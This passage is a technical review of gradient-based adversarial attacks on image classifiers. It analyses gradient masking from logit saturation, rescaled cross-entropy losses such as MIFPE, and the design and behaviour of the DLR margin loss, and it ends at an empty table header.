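Carlini and Wagner describe the l2 and pixel-count attacks as slightly worse on distilled networks and the l-infinity attack as about equal. The distances were only slightly larger on MNIST, but the l2 and l-infinity distances nearly doubled on CIFAR-10. Distillation may have added a little real robustness there, or the search may have worked less well. Even so, the l-infinity distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.023, or about 6/255, which is within the common budget of 8/255.

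The temperature made no difference to the distance. In the original work, the attack's success on MNIST fell from 91% at temperature 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. Carlini and Wagner trained networks across the same range and found a correlation of −0.05 between the temperature and the mean distance of their l2 attack. The 25% rise in distance on MNIST therefore probably came from something else, such as the soft labels or chance variation between trained networks.

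Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradients. They set the confidence parameter κ high to generate images that an ordinary MNIST network strongly misclassified, then tested them on the distilled network. Every image transferred at κ = 40, whereas κ = 20 was enough between two ordinary networks. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which used distillation as a baseline defence, concluded that distillation can even leave a network more vulnerable than no defence.

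### Dividing the logits by the temperature

An attacker who knows T can still use cross-entropy by computing it from softmax(z/T). In the example, dividing by T turns (800, 200, −100) back into (8, 2, −1), which restores the gradient. According to Carlini and Wagner, this division also stops L-BFGS from failing.

Carlini and Wagner had used this repair before they published the CW loss. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), they modified the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used, which switches a few pixels fully on or off and chooses them by how much they favour the target class. The original attack had succeeded 0.45% of the time on a distilled MNIST network. Carlini and Wagner took the gradient from softmax(z/T), scored pixels singly instead of in pairs, and replaced a product in the score with a difference. Because probabilities sum to 1, using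 the new score amounts to choosing the pixel that most raises the target's probability. The modified attack, which used no margin loss, succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an undistilled network, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45.

Using logits does not by itself make an attack work on distilled networks. An older version of the pixel attack took its gradients from the logits and, according to Carlini and Wagner, also fails on these networks. It accepts a change only if the target's logit rises and the sum of all the other logits falls, so a class with no chance of being predicted can make it reject a useful change. The CW loss avoids this problem because it compares the target's logit with only the largest of the others. Carlini and Wagner argue that inflated logits make the problem worse. However, the attack's rule depends only on the signs of these changes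 and the ranking of pixels, and multiplying every logit by 100 alters neither, so some other property of distilled networks must contribute.

The fast gradient sign method is similarly puzzling. Carlini and Wagner state that it still failed when the logits were divided by T, and that they cannot explain why. They give no figures and cite *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), which reports that the method, with a budget of 0.3, had a success rate of 88.03% on an undistilled MNIST network and below 1.5% on one distilled at temperature 100. That report does not describe dividing the logits during the attack, so the only evidence that division fails is Carlini and Wagner's single sentence. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* reports that fast gradient sign examples computed on an undistilled substitute fooled distilled networks at all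 three temperatures tested. Single sign steps that work therefore exist, but the distilled network's own gradient does not lead to them. If distillation only inflated the logits, dividing them by T would restore the gradient's direction.

*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and puts the first network's uncertainty into the labels instead. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan et al., 2024) found that badly miscalibrated confidence also masks gradients in text classifiers, and recommends adjusting the temperature at test time in every robustness evaluation. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) claims that high training temperatures bring "enormous robustness" against untargeted gradient attacks. If such a network runs at a lower temperature after training, its logits are inflated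 just as in distillation, so the claim also needs to be tested with an adjusted temperature.

### Floating-point error as a general explanation

*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) extended the numerical explanation to defences in general. It calls relative error in the computed gradient a fundamental reason why attacks overestimate robustness. The key quantity is Δ, the gap between the largest and second-largest logits. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with Neural level sets, a defence from 2019, Δ ran into the thousands, far beyond the point of underflow. It stayed below 10 on a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and below 1 with a defence called Hypersphere embedding. Underflow cannot explain failed attacks on the last two networks, so Yu and Xu attribute those failures partly to rounding.

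They tested this by rescaling the logits at every step so that the gap always had a chosen size s. Cross-entropy attacks on TRADES worked best with s near 1. In a two-class calculation, the relative rounding error was also smallest near 1. Their loss, MIFPE (for "minimising the impact of floating-point errors"), builds in this value:

MIFPE(x, y) = CE(s · z / Δ, y), with s = 1

The code treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so MIFPE is the temperature repair with a new temperature for each image and step. The attacker does not need to know how the network was trained. In the earlier example, the logits of both networks become (1.33, 0.33, −0.17), and their weights in the gradient are −0.37, 0.23 and 0.14.

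Yu and Xu ran 100 iterations of PGD with momentum and a decreasing step size, changing only the loss. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 under an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The last column gives the lowest published figure, from ensembles of attacks with at least 4,900 iterations.

| Defence | CE | CW | DLR | MIFPE | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.06 | 39.77 |
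| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43 | 55.35 | 56.21 | 53.85 | 53.74 |
| TRADES | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.22 | 53.08 |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75 | 45.81 | 46.89 | 43.57 | 43.21 |

MIFPE was the strongest of the four losses in all 40 of their comparisons, which also covered MNIST, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and l2 budgets. On the 19 CIFAR-10 networks under l-infinity, it lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.0 point more than CW. The choice of loss mattered more than search details. On TRADES, adding momentum and the step schedule lowered robust accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.3 points for each loss, while replacing cross-entropy with MIFPE lowered it by about 2 points.

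Rescaling also made the fast gradient sign method more effective on one network, where a single step left a robust accuracy of 79.83% with cross-entropy and 49.76% with MIFPE. The failure that Carlini and Wagner could not explain is therefore not a general feature of saturated networks. The table's caption names the network as TRADES, but the accompanying PGD figures match Neural level sets, so the captions of two tables appear to be swapped.

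There is strong evidence that underflow weakens the cross-entropy attack. Where Δ is enormous, cross-entropy barely lowers accuracy from its clean value of 81.30%, while CW lowers it almost as much as MIFPE does. The evidence that rounding also matters is much weaker. Yu and Xu repeated their scaling experiment in half, single and double precision and found a similar pattern in all three, with almost no change in accuracy under ordinary PGD. Double precision has about 500 million times less rounding error than single precision, so switching to it should have strengthened the attack if rounding were holding it back. Yu and Xu conclude only that higher precision is not a practical remedy.

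MIFPE's advantage may have another source, judging by the formulas. Dividing by Δ changes how cross-entropy distributes its weight among the wrong classes, even in exact arithmetic. For the logits (8, 2, −1), ordinary cross-entropy gives the runner-up 20 times the weight of the third class, and MIFPE gives it 1.6 times. Where Δ is below 1, as with Hypersphere embedding, the division enlarges the logits and shifts weight toward the runner-up. The margin losses, CW and DLR, did worse than cross-entropy on several networks, and Yu and Xu suggest a related reason, that these losses discard most of the logits. They tested this by making all but the top few logits underflow, and the attack grew stronger as they included more logits. Including more logits also required a smaller scale factor, however, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.

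### Four cases of rounding error

Yu and colleagues tried in July 2025 to derive the best value of s instead of finding it by experiment. They write the gradient of the rescaled cross-entropy as a sum over gaps between neighbouring logits and look for the s that minimises an upper bound on the relative error of the terms that matter. The answer depends on whether the attack is targeted and whether it has succeeded. With c = s/Δ, and with the probabilities computed from the rescaled logits, minimising the bound means maximising these quantities:

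| Attack | Stage | Quantity to maximise | Chosen s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Not yet successful | c(1 − p_(1)) | Solution of s = ΔB(B − 1)/A |
| Untargeted | Successful | c · p_(1) | max(1, λΔ/(z_(1) − z_y)) |
| Targeted | Not yet successful | c(p_(1) − p_t) | max(1, λΔ/(z_(1) − z_t)) |
| Targeted | Successful | c(1 − p_(1)) | Solution of s = ΔB(B − 1)/A |

Here p_(1) is the largest probability, and λ is the gap at which underflow begins, about 103 in single precision. B is the sum of e^{c(z_j − z_(1))} over all classes, and A is the same sum with each term multiplied by z_(1) − z_j. Both depend on s, so the formula in the first and last rows is an implicit equation to solve. In the two middle rows, the quantity grows with s, limited only by underflow.

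The proposed loss, T-MIFPE, recomputes s before every step:

T-MIFPE(x, y) = CE(s* · z / Δ, y)

Here s* is the value from the table. For an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, the change from MIFPE is slight. With two classes, the equation reduces to s = 1 + e^{−s}, whose solution is about 1.28, and s = 1 comes within 4% of the maximum. The paper's ten-class example gives a solution of about 1.27.

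The measured gains are correspondingly small. T-MIFPE's largest gain over MIFPE was 0.19 points, with robust accuracy of 47.05% against 47.24% on a CIFAR-10 network trained with MMA, another form of adversarial training. On two ImageNet networks it did slightly worse than MIFPE, with 30.08% against 30.06% and 25.72% against 25.64%. GAMA-PGD, a competing attack with the same number of iterations, was stronger on four networks. The experiments covered only untargeted attacks, so the two targeted cases remain untested. The CE, CW and DLR figures are identical to those from 2023 although the step schedule is different, so they probably come from the earlier runs rather than a replication.

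The derivation also makes the doubtful assumption that the largest possible rounding error is 2^−23 in single precision, whatever the size of the gradient. Floating-point rounding error normally shrinks in proportion to the number being rounded. A fixed error is realistic for the subtraction p_y − 1 when p_y is close to 1, but not for the small probabilities that multiply the other logit gradients.

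### Whether a well-scaled cross-entropy replaces the margin loss

The published results for untargeted PGD with a fixed step schedule favour MIFPE over CW, though they come from MIFPE's designers. On a saturated network such as Neural level sets, the two are practically equal, at 40.06% and 40.07%. An attacker who only wants to escape underflow gains nothing by using MIFPE instead of CW.

Near the decision boundary, MIFPE also becomes a margin loss. For the logits (5, 4.9, 3), the gap Δ between the top two is 0.1, and rescaling puts the third logit 20 below the first. The third class then has a gradient weight of about 10^−9, while the true class and the runner-up have weights of −0.27 and 0.27, which is the CW gradient times a constant. Ordinary cross-entropy still gives the third class about 13% of the weight on the wrong classes. This difference may be why MIFPE succeeded on some TRADES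 images where cross-entropy came close to the boundary and stalled, though Yu and Xu attribute this pattern to rounding.

MIFPE is a poor measure of progress, however. Its value is 0.46 at (8, 2, −1) and 0.31 at (5, 4.9, 3), so it falls as the attack gets closer to success. APGD relies on comparing loss values, and MIFPE can make those comparisons wrong. Possibly for this reason, APGD with MIFPE left 40.49% on the saturated network in the table with the swapped caption, slightly more than the 40.06% of plain PGD. Yu and Xu tracked the logit difference to see whether an attack had crossed the boundary. An adaptive attack that takes its gradient from MIFPE would still need a margin to measure its progress.

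Good scaling does not make a single attack reliable either. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with MMA, robust accuracy was 47.05% under T-MIFPE and 48.66% under CW, but 39.76% under AutoAttack.

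## A network with rescaled logits: the construction of the DLR loss

Rescaling the logits can make cross-entropy work again on a saturated network, but the attacker has to choose the scale. Croce and Hein wanted a loss that doesn't depend on the scale. They began with an experiment that changes only the scale of one network's logits.

### One network at four scales

The network came from Atzmon and colleagues, whose Neural level sets defence produces very large logits. It classifies 81.30% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Croce and Hein made four versions of it by dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. They attacked each version with 100 iterations of PGD on cross-entropy, using 1,000 test images and an l-infinity budget of 0.031. The four versions make the same decision on every image, so they have the same adversarial examples, and any difference in measured robustness must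 come from the attack.

For each divisor, they plotted the robust accuracy and the share of gradient entries that were zero on correctly classified images. With the original logits, almost every entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone made the robustness estimate much more accurate. In a larger test on the original network, with five restarts and the full test set, PGD on cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 78.94%, while AutoAttack left 40.22%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so they must have used an attack that did not fail in this way.

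The divisor has to be so large because of the softmax. If we ignore the other classes and the true class's logit leads the runner-up's by 3,000, which is plausible for this network, cross-entropy puts the following weight on the runner-up's logit gradient in single precision:

| Divisor | Lead after division | Weight on the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 300 | 0 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.00000000000009 |
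| 1,000 | 3 | 0.05 |

The lead at which the gradient vanishes also depends on the number format. According to Yu and colleagues, e^−λ becomes zero at a λ of about 16.6 in half precision and 744.4 in double precision. A lead of 30 would therefore give no gradient in half precision, but even a lead of 300 would give one in double precision.

### From the CW loss to a ratio

The CW loss does not have this problem. Croce and Hein say it is directly connected to the classifier's decision, because if an adversarial example exists, the global maximum of the loss is positive. They object that the loss scales with the logits, so an extreme rescaling "could in principle be used to induce gradient masking".

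A sign step ignores a constant factor, so rescaling would matter in practice only if it made gradient entries too small to store. The smallest positive number in single precision is about 1.4 × 10^−45, so an entry of 0.001 becomes zero only after division by more than about 10^42. Cross-entropy, by contrast, failed on a network whose logits were too large by a factor of only 100 to 1,000.

Scale has more effect on attacks that use the size of the loss. In Carlini and Wagner's smallest-perturbation attack, multiplying the logits by 100 has the same effect as multiplying the constant c by 100, so the search over c has to compensate. Scale also matters in plain gradient ascent, where the length of each step depends on the length of the gradient.

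To remove the scale, one can divide the CW loss by another quantity that grows in proportion to the logits. Dividing by the largest logit alone would spoil the shift invariance: the logits (5, 3, 1) would give −0.4, and the same logits shifted by 7 would give −0.17. The divisor therefore has to be a difference of logits too. The difference between the two largest will not do, because every correctly classified input would then have the value −1. Croce and Hein chose the difference between the largest and the third-largest:

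DLR(x, y) = (max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Dividing by another difference between logits, such as the largest minus the smallest, would also give both invariances. Croce and Hein justify their choice by its effect on the search. The ratio favours points where the logits of the true class and the runner-up are close together and that of the third class is well below them, which they describe as a bias toward changing the decision.

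While the input is correctly classified, the true class has the largest logit. Writing z_2 and z_3 for the next two, the loss becomes

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − z_2) / (z_y − z_3)

Since z_2 lies between z_3 and z_y, this value lies between −1 and 0. It is −1 when the second and third classes tie and approaches 0 at the decision boundary. After a misclassification the loss is positive, and increasing it further lowers the true class's logit relative to the others. If the true class falls to third place, the numerator and the divisor are equal, so the loss stays at 1 and its gradient is zero. This doesn't matter if the attacker only counts errors, because the attack has already succeeded.

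### The gradient and the third class

The gradient shows what the divisor changes. For a correctly classified input, the quotient rule gives these weights on the three logit gradients, up to the positive factor 1/(z_y − z_3)²:

- true class: −(z_2 − z_3)
- runner-up: +(z_y − z_3)
- third class: −(z_y − z_2)

All other classes have a weight of zero. One can regroup the terms, again up to a positive factor, as

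∇DLR ∝ (z_2 − z_3) ∇(z_2 − z_y) + (z_y − z_2) ∇(z_2 − z_3)

The first term is the CW gradient, which brings the runner-up closer to the true class. The second separates the runner-up from the third class. Their relative weights depend on where the runner-up's logit lies between the other two. When the true class is far ahead and the second and third classes are close, the second term dominates. Near the decision boundary, the second term becomes small and DLR behaves almost like CW.

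The following table compares the three losses, with the true class first. The last row multiplies the logits of the first by 100.

| Logits | Loss | Value | Weights on the logit gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1 | CE | 0.00046 | −0.00046, 0.00034, 0.00012 |
| 10, 2, 1 | CW | −8 | −1, 1, 0 |
| 10, 2, 1 | DLR | −0.89 | −0.012, 0.111, −0.099 |
| 10, 9, 1 | CE | 0.31 | −0.269, 0.269, 0.0001 |
| 10, 9, 1 | CW | −1 | −1, 1, 0 |
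| 10, 9, 1 | DLR | −0.11 | −0.099, 0.111, −0.012 |
| 1000, 200, 100 | CE | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1000, 200, 100 | CW | −800 | −1, 1, 0 |
| 1000, 200, 100 | DLR | −0.89 | −0.00012, 0.00111, −0.00099 |

When the logits are (10, 2, 1), with the true class first, the gradient of DLR is eight times as large in magnitude for the third logit as for the true one, so an attack mostly widens the gap between the second and third logits. At (10, 9, 1), the gradient is eight times as large for the true logit as for the third. Maximizing cross-entropy pushes the third logit up, while maximizing DLR pushes it down. CW does not depend on the third logit.

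Multiplying the logits by 100 makes their gradients 100 times as large. The DLR weights become 1/100 as large, so the gradient of the DLR loss with respect to the pixels doesn't change. The CW gradient becomes 100 times as long but keeps its direction, and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. With sign steps, any practical difference between CW and DLR on such a network must therefore come from the direction of their gradients. If the scale instead varies from input to input, it can also change the direction of the CW gradient.

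DLR needs the third class to be invariant to both scaling and shifting of the logits. If a loss stays constant when all the logits grow in proportion, its slope in that direction is zero, so the sum of each logit times its weight in the gradient must be zero. For DLR at (10, 2, 1), this sum is −1 × 10 + 9 × 2 − 8 × 1 = 0. Shift invariance also requires the weights themselves to sum to zero. Weights on the true class and the runner-up alone can meet both conditions only if both weights are zero. In a three-class network, the two conditions fix the weights up to a common factor, so the gradient of any other loss with both invariances lies along the same line as DLR's.

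The direction can even determine whether an attack brightens or darkens a given pixel. Suppose brightening a pixel by one unit raises the three logits by 3, 2 and 1. At (10, 2, 1), CW darkens the pixel because brightening it would raise the true class's logit more than the runner-up's. Cross-entropy also darkens it. DLR brightens it, since −1 × 3 + 9 × 2 − 8 × 1 is positive. The logits then become (13, 4, 2). The true class's lead over the runner-up has grown from 8 to 9, but DLR has risen from −0.89 to −0.82 because the lead over the third class has grown proportionally more, from 9 to 11. At (10, 9, 1), all three losses darken the pixel.

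DLR can therefore rise while the true class's lead grows, which weakens Croce and Hein's argument that the divisor favours a change of decision. Among correctly classified inputs, the loss is highest at the decision boundary, but following its gradient from far away need not lead there. APGD stores the point with the highest loss and returns to it after halving the step size. With DLR, the true class may have a larger lead at that point than at others the search has visited.

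### The three losses on the original network

Croce and Hein also attacked the Atzmon network with each of the three losses without rescaling it. Each attack used 100 iterations and five restarts. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for PGD with three fixed step sizes and for APGD.

| Loss | PGD, step ε/10 | PGD, step ε/4 | PGD, step 2ε | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 78.94 | 78.94 | 78.94 | 78.94 |
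| CW | 40.37 | 40.28 | 42.30 | about 40 |
| DLR | 57.45 | 51.99 | 44.62 | 44.50 |

Cross-entropy gave the same figure with step sizes that differed by a factor of 20. A gradient of zero for nearly every image would explain this, since the step size would then have no effect. The few successes probably came from random starting points or from images that were already close to the boundary.

CW was the strongest of the three losses even on this network, which Croce and Hein had used to motivate DLR. Both margin losses avoided the problem of scale, so scale invariance gave DLR no advantage over CW. DLR's performance also depended heavily on the step size. It left robust accuracy 17 percentage points higher than CW did with the smallest steps, but only about 2 points higher with the largest.

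Croce and Hein suspect that when very large steps work best, a defence has made the loss surface unsuitable for gradient methods, so the attack works more like an informed random search. On this network, however, CW did well with small steps, so the difficulty must come at least partly from the surface that DLR creates from the same logits. One possible reason, based on the gradient formula, is that small steps follow the local direction closely, and far from the boundary that direction may do little to reduce the true class's lead. Croce and Hein did not test this explanation.

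Scale invariance has another drawback when the attacker needs the wrong class to win by a wide margin, because DLR can give the same value to a narrow lead and a wide one. With the true class first, the logits (1, 1.2, 0.8) and (1, 3, −1) both give a DLR value of 0.5, although the wrong class's lead is ten times as large at the second point. The CW loss rises from 0.2 at the first point to 2 at the second, and cross-entropy rises from 1.11 to 2.14.

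This difference matters for randomised defences, which add randomness to the network's output, so an adversarial example that barely succeeds on one run may fail on the next. Croce and Hein point out that maximising cross-entropy minimises the network's confidence in the true class, which helps when misclassification alone is not enough. In all nine of their tests on randomised defences, APGD with cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy more than APGD with untargeted DLR. On the JEM-0 network, robust accuracy was 7.19% with cross-entropy and 12.63% with DLR. AutoAttack therefore keeps cross-entropy alongside DLR.

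### The targeted form

For a targeted attack, one might simply replace the runner-up in the numerator with the target class t. This fails when the target ranks third. On a correctly classified input, the loss would be −(z_y − z_3)/(z_y − z_3), which is −1 whatever the logits are. The gradient would be zero, and the attack could not raise the target any further. Croce and Hein avoid this by replacing the third logit in the divisor with the average of the third and fourth:

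Targeted-DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

With logits (10, 4, 2, 0), where the first class is the true class and the third is the target, the old divisor gives a loss of −8/8 = −1. Raising the target's logit to 3 gives −7/7 = −1, so the loss doesn't change. With the new divisor, the same step raises the loss from −8/9 ≈ −0.89 to −7/8.5 ≈ −0.82.

The rank of the target still affects the direction of the gradient. The next table gives the weights for the same four logits, with each weight multiplied by 81 to remove the fractions.

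| Target | Loss | True class | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second class | −0.67 | −3 | 9 | −3 | −3 |
| Third class | −0.89 | −1 | 0 | 5 | −4 |
| Fourth class | −1.11 | 1 | 0 | −5 | 4 |

When the target ranks fourth or lower, the gradient raises the true class's logit as well as the target's, because the loss is below −1 and raising the largest logit brings it closer to −1. Once the target reaches third place, the gradient lowers the true class's logit.

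On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack uses all nine wrong classes as targets. For a correctly classified image, seven of them rank fourth or lower at the start, so the runs that target them begin with a positive weight on the true class. Targeted DLR was still usually stronger than untargeted DLR on CIFAR-10. The early steps can still move the target up the ranking, after which the gradient also pushes the true class's logit down.

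The sign of the targeted loss depends only on whether the target class t scores above the true class, so unlike the sign of the untargeted loss, it does not always show whether the input is misclassified. A positive loss guarantees an error, but not necessarily the prediction t, because another class may score higher still. The loss can also be negative on a misclassified input, if another class scores highest and t scores below the true class.

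### Two-class networks and the modified DLR loss

The DLR loss needs at least three classes, and its targeted form needs at least four. *Busting the Paper Ballot* states that the loss requires more than three classes, but the reason it gives is that the third-largest logit does not exist with fewer than three, which makes the minimum three.

With only two classes, no choice of divisor can give DLR a useful gradient while keeping it invariant to both shifts and scaling. A shift-invariant loss can depend only on the difference between the two logits, and if it is also scale-invariant, only on the sign of that difference. Such a loss can distinguish a correct prediction from an error, but its gradient is zero on both sides of the decision boundary. An attacker on a two-class network therefore has to give up one of the invariances, and dropping the DLR divisor removes scale invariance.

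*Busting the Paper Ballot* gives a practical example from classifiers that sort ballot ovals into blank and marked. For one image, a ResNet-20 network produced the logits 49.218 and −48.582, a gap of 97.8, and the computed cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero. For a similar image with a gap of 36.6, the gradient was nonzero. At a gap of 97.8, whether underflow occurs depends on how the hardware treats very small numbers.

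The paper reports attacks on six types of network using APGD with cross-entropy and with the CW loss. The table shows the robust accuracy (%) of three networks trained on a dataset that includes artificial ambiguous marks.

| Network | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CE | 16.8 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| ResNet-20 | CW | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | CE | 100 | 49.2 | 0 | 45.3 |
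| VGG-16 | CW | 100 | 49.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear SVM | CE | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear SVM | CW | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |

The cross-entropy figures for the first two networks cannot reflect real robustness. Every perturbation within 64/255 is also within 255/255, so a larger budget can never make a network more robust. The two losses gave the same results on the linear support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that had no zero gradients on images of ordinary blank and filled ovals.

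That agreement is what the formulas predict. With two classes,

CE(x, y) = log(1 + e^{CW(x, y)})

The two losses therefore rank any two points in the same order, and in exact arithmetic they also give the same sign steps. APGD would follow the same path with either loss if it started from the same point with the same settings.

A milder form of the problem occurred in the 2026 study *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, on CaiT-C, a vision transformer with about 57 million parameters and two output classes. At a budget of 255/255, APGD with cross-entropy reduced five other networks to 0% robust accuracy but left CaiT-C at 1.7%, or about 17 of the 1,000 test images. With the CW loss, CaiT-C also fell to 0%. The CW attack used 1,500 steps, and the researchers had tuned its settings until it succeeded, so limited precision may not account for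 all 17 images. Scale invariance did not contribute to the improvement, because the CW loss is not scale-invariant.

Both studies label these results "DLR" in their tables, but the results are evidence about CW. *Busting the Paper Ballot* notes that its loss worked as expected even without the divisor meant to prevent gradient masking, so replacing the softmax probabilities with a difference of logits was enough on these networks.

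## Five defences on which the two margin losses disagree

DLR was weaker than CW on the saturated network that motivated its design, but stronger on five other CIFAR-10 networks, by up to 27 percentage points. Croce and Hein attacked each of them with 100 iterations of APGD and five restarts, changing only the loss. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent under an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

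| Defence | No attack | CE | CW | DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 90.0 | 62.0 | 51.6 | 49.0 | 36.6 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.3 | 69.4 | 64.4 | 49.4 | 36.5 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 91.5 | 54.8 | 53.0 | 48.4 | 34.2 |
| Bilateral training, network 1 | 92.8 | 57.2 | 54.7 | 40.3 | 29.4 |
| Bilateral training, network 2 | 92.8 | 67.8 | 63.8 | 36.6 | 26.9 |

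Croce and Hein report that the largest gap between CW and DLR is 21 points rather than 27, because they compared the best result for each loss across APGD and several versions of PGD. In that comparison, CW beat DLR by at most 5 points on any network. Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 defended networks in total, and the average APGD scores of CW and DLR over that whole group differ by only about one point. Even DLR left robust accuracy 10 to 14 points higher than AutoAttack did, which also includes attacks aimed at individual wrong classes.

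### Training methods

All four methods are variants of adversarial training, and Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, summarise how they work:

- Feature scattering (Zhang and Wang, 2019) computes the training perturbations from the network's internal features and trains on the results with smoothed labels.
- Adversarial interpolation (Zhang and Xu, 2020) generates the perturbed images with an interpolation scheme and pairs them with adversarial labels.
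- Sensible adversarial learning (Kim and Wang, 2020) stops perturbing a training image once its loss passes a threshold, for example when the probability of the true class has fallen to 0.7.
- Bilateral adversarial training (Wang and Zhang, 2019) perturbs the images with PGD and perturbs the labels as well. Croce and Hein tested two of its networks, R-MOSA-LA-4 and R-MC-LA-4.

According to Ma and colleagues, all of these defences except sensible learning use label smoothing. Ordinary training sets the target probability of the true class to 1. Label smoothing lowers that target and spreads the rest over the wrong classes. If the target is 0.5 for the true class and the other nine share the remainder equally, cross-entropy is lowest when the true logit exceeds every wrong logit by log 9, or about 2.2. Training therefore limits this gap and pushes the wrong logits toward equal values.

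### Very large steps

Croce and Hein also ran PGD with fixed step sizes. The table compares their smallest and largest steps, without momentum.

| Defence | CW, step ε/10 | CW, step 2ε | DLR, step ε/10 | DLR, step 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 55.98 | 48.59 | 55.69 | 46.57 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 67.00 | 57.87 | 59.16 | 46.72 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 56.85 | 50.26 | 52.42 | 48.09 |
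| Bilateral training, network 1 | 59.93 | 52.56 | 61.40 | 38.23 |
| Bilateral training, network 2 | 66.49 | 56.71 | 54.84 | 35.15 |

On all five networks and with both losses, steps of 2ε worked better than both small steps and APGD. On most other networks, steps of 2ε worked much worse. Croce and Hein take this as a sign of gradient masking.

With steps this large, every pixel with a non-zero gradient lands on an edge of its range. PGD then jumps between corners of the permitted set and never tests points in the interior. Momentum interferes with these jumps. On adversarial interpolation, adding momentum to CW with steps of 2ε raised the accuracy under attack from 57.87% to 64.19%, close to the result of APGD, which also uses momentum.

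DLR's advantage also depends on the step size. With small steps, DLR had almost no advantage on feature scattering and was 1.5 points worse than CW on the first bilateral network. With steps of 2ε, it was 14 points better than CW on that network. An explanation of the disagreement has to account for both the effect of step size and the APGD scores.

### A scale that varies with the input

The formulas suggest one candidate. Write the logits as z(x) = s(x) · u(x), where s(x) is a positive number that sets their scale and u(x) holds their relative values. DLR does not depend on s at all. For CW, the product rule gives

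∇CW(z) = s ∇CW(u) + CW(u) ∇s

While the input is correctly classified, CW(u) is negative, so the second term points toward smaller s. An attack can therefore raise CW toward 0 by shrinking all the logits together, without moving the input closer to the decision boundary. For example, shrinking the logits from (10, 4, 0) to (2, 0.8, 0) raises CW from −6 to −1.2 but leaves DLR at −0.6. If s is the same for every input, ∇s is zero and this problem does not arise.

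A scale that varies with the input can move the attack in the wrong direction. Suppose the attacker controls a single number t between −1 and 1, starting at t = 0. Let u(t) = (1, 1.25t, −2), with the true class first, and s(t) = e^{2t}.

| t | Logits | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.14, −0.17, −0.27 | −0.30 | −0.75 |
| 0 | 1, 0, −2 | −1 | −0.33 |
| 0.3 | 1.82, 0.68, −3.64 | −1.14 | −0.21 |
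| 1 | 7.39, 9.24, −14.78 | 1.85 | 0.08 |

The network makes an error for every t above 0.8. DLR rises steadily toward that region. CW falls between 0 and 0.3, so small steps that increase CW from t = 0 lead left and end at −1, where the prediction is still correct. Cross-entropy also rises to the left, from 0.35 at t = 0 to 0.88 at t = −1. The highest CW value in the range is still at the adversarial end, and small steps from a random start above 0.3 would reach it.

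Neither Croce and Hein nor Ma and colleagues tested this explanation on the five networks. It fits the APGD scores, in which both CE and CW trail DLR, but not all of the results with small steps, because in the example DLR needs no large steps to win. Dividing CW by some other spread of the logits, such as the largest minus the smallest, could test the explanation. If that loss did as well as DLR, the scale would be the likely cause, and if not, the third class would matter too.

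### Imbalanced gradients and margin decomposition

Ma and colleagues call the CW gradient imbalanced when one of its two terms, ∇z_max or ∇(−z_y), dominates and pushes the attack in a poor direction. Here z_max is the runner-up's logit and z_y is the true class's. The sum of the two terms is still the direction in which CW rises fastest locally, so the imbalance can do harm only if CW soon stops rising in that direction. They found an image where this happened on the adversarial interpolation network. CW stayed flat along the sign of ∇(−z_y) but rose sharply in the opposite direction, in which the true class's logit also rises.

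The example with t behaves the same way. At t = 0, moving right raises the true logit at a rate of 2 and the runner-up's at a rate of 1.25, so the −z_y term outweighs the z_max term and the attack moves left. An attack on z_max alone would move right and succeed. A varying scale can produce imbalanced gradients, so evidence of imbalance does not rule out a varying scale.

Their measure, the gradient imbalance ratio, uses only the pixels where the two terms have opposite signs. It adds up the size of the CW gradient over the pixels where z_max dominates, does the same for the pixels where −z_y dominates, and divides the larger sum by the smaller, so a ratio of 1 means the terms are balanced. On 1,000 test images, several of these defences had much higher ratios than a network with standard adversarial training. Ma and colleagues then ran 20-step PGD on single terms. Attacking z_max alone did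 more damage than attacking the full margin on networks from all four methods, but less on the network with standard adversarial training.

The margin decomposition (MD) attack builds on this finding. It runs 20 steps on a single term, alternating between z_max and −z_y from one restart to the next, and then 80 steps on the full CW loss. In both stages the step size starts at 2ε and shrinks to zero. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for MD and three other attacks. ODI starts with two steps along a random combination of the logits and then follows the margin loss. The DLR column comes from untargeted APGD. The bilateral network in the table is a third one, R-MOSA-LA-8.

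| Defence | PGD on CE | ODI | DLR | MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
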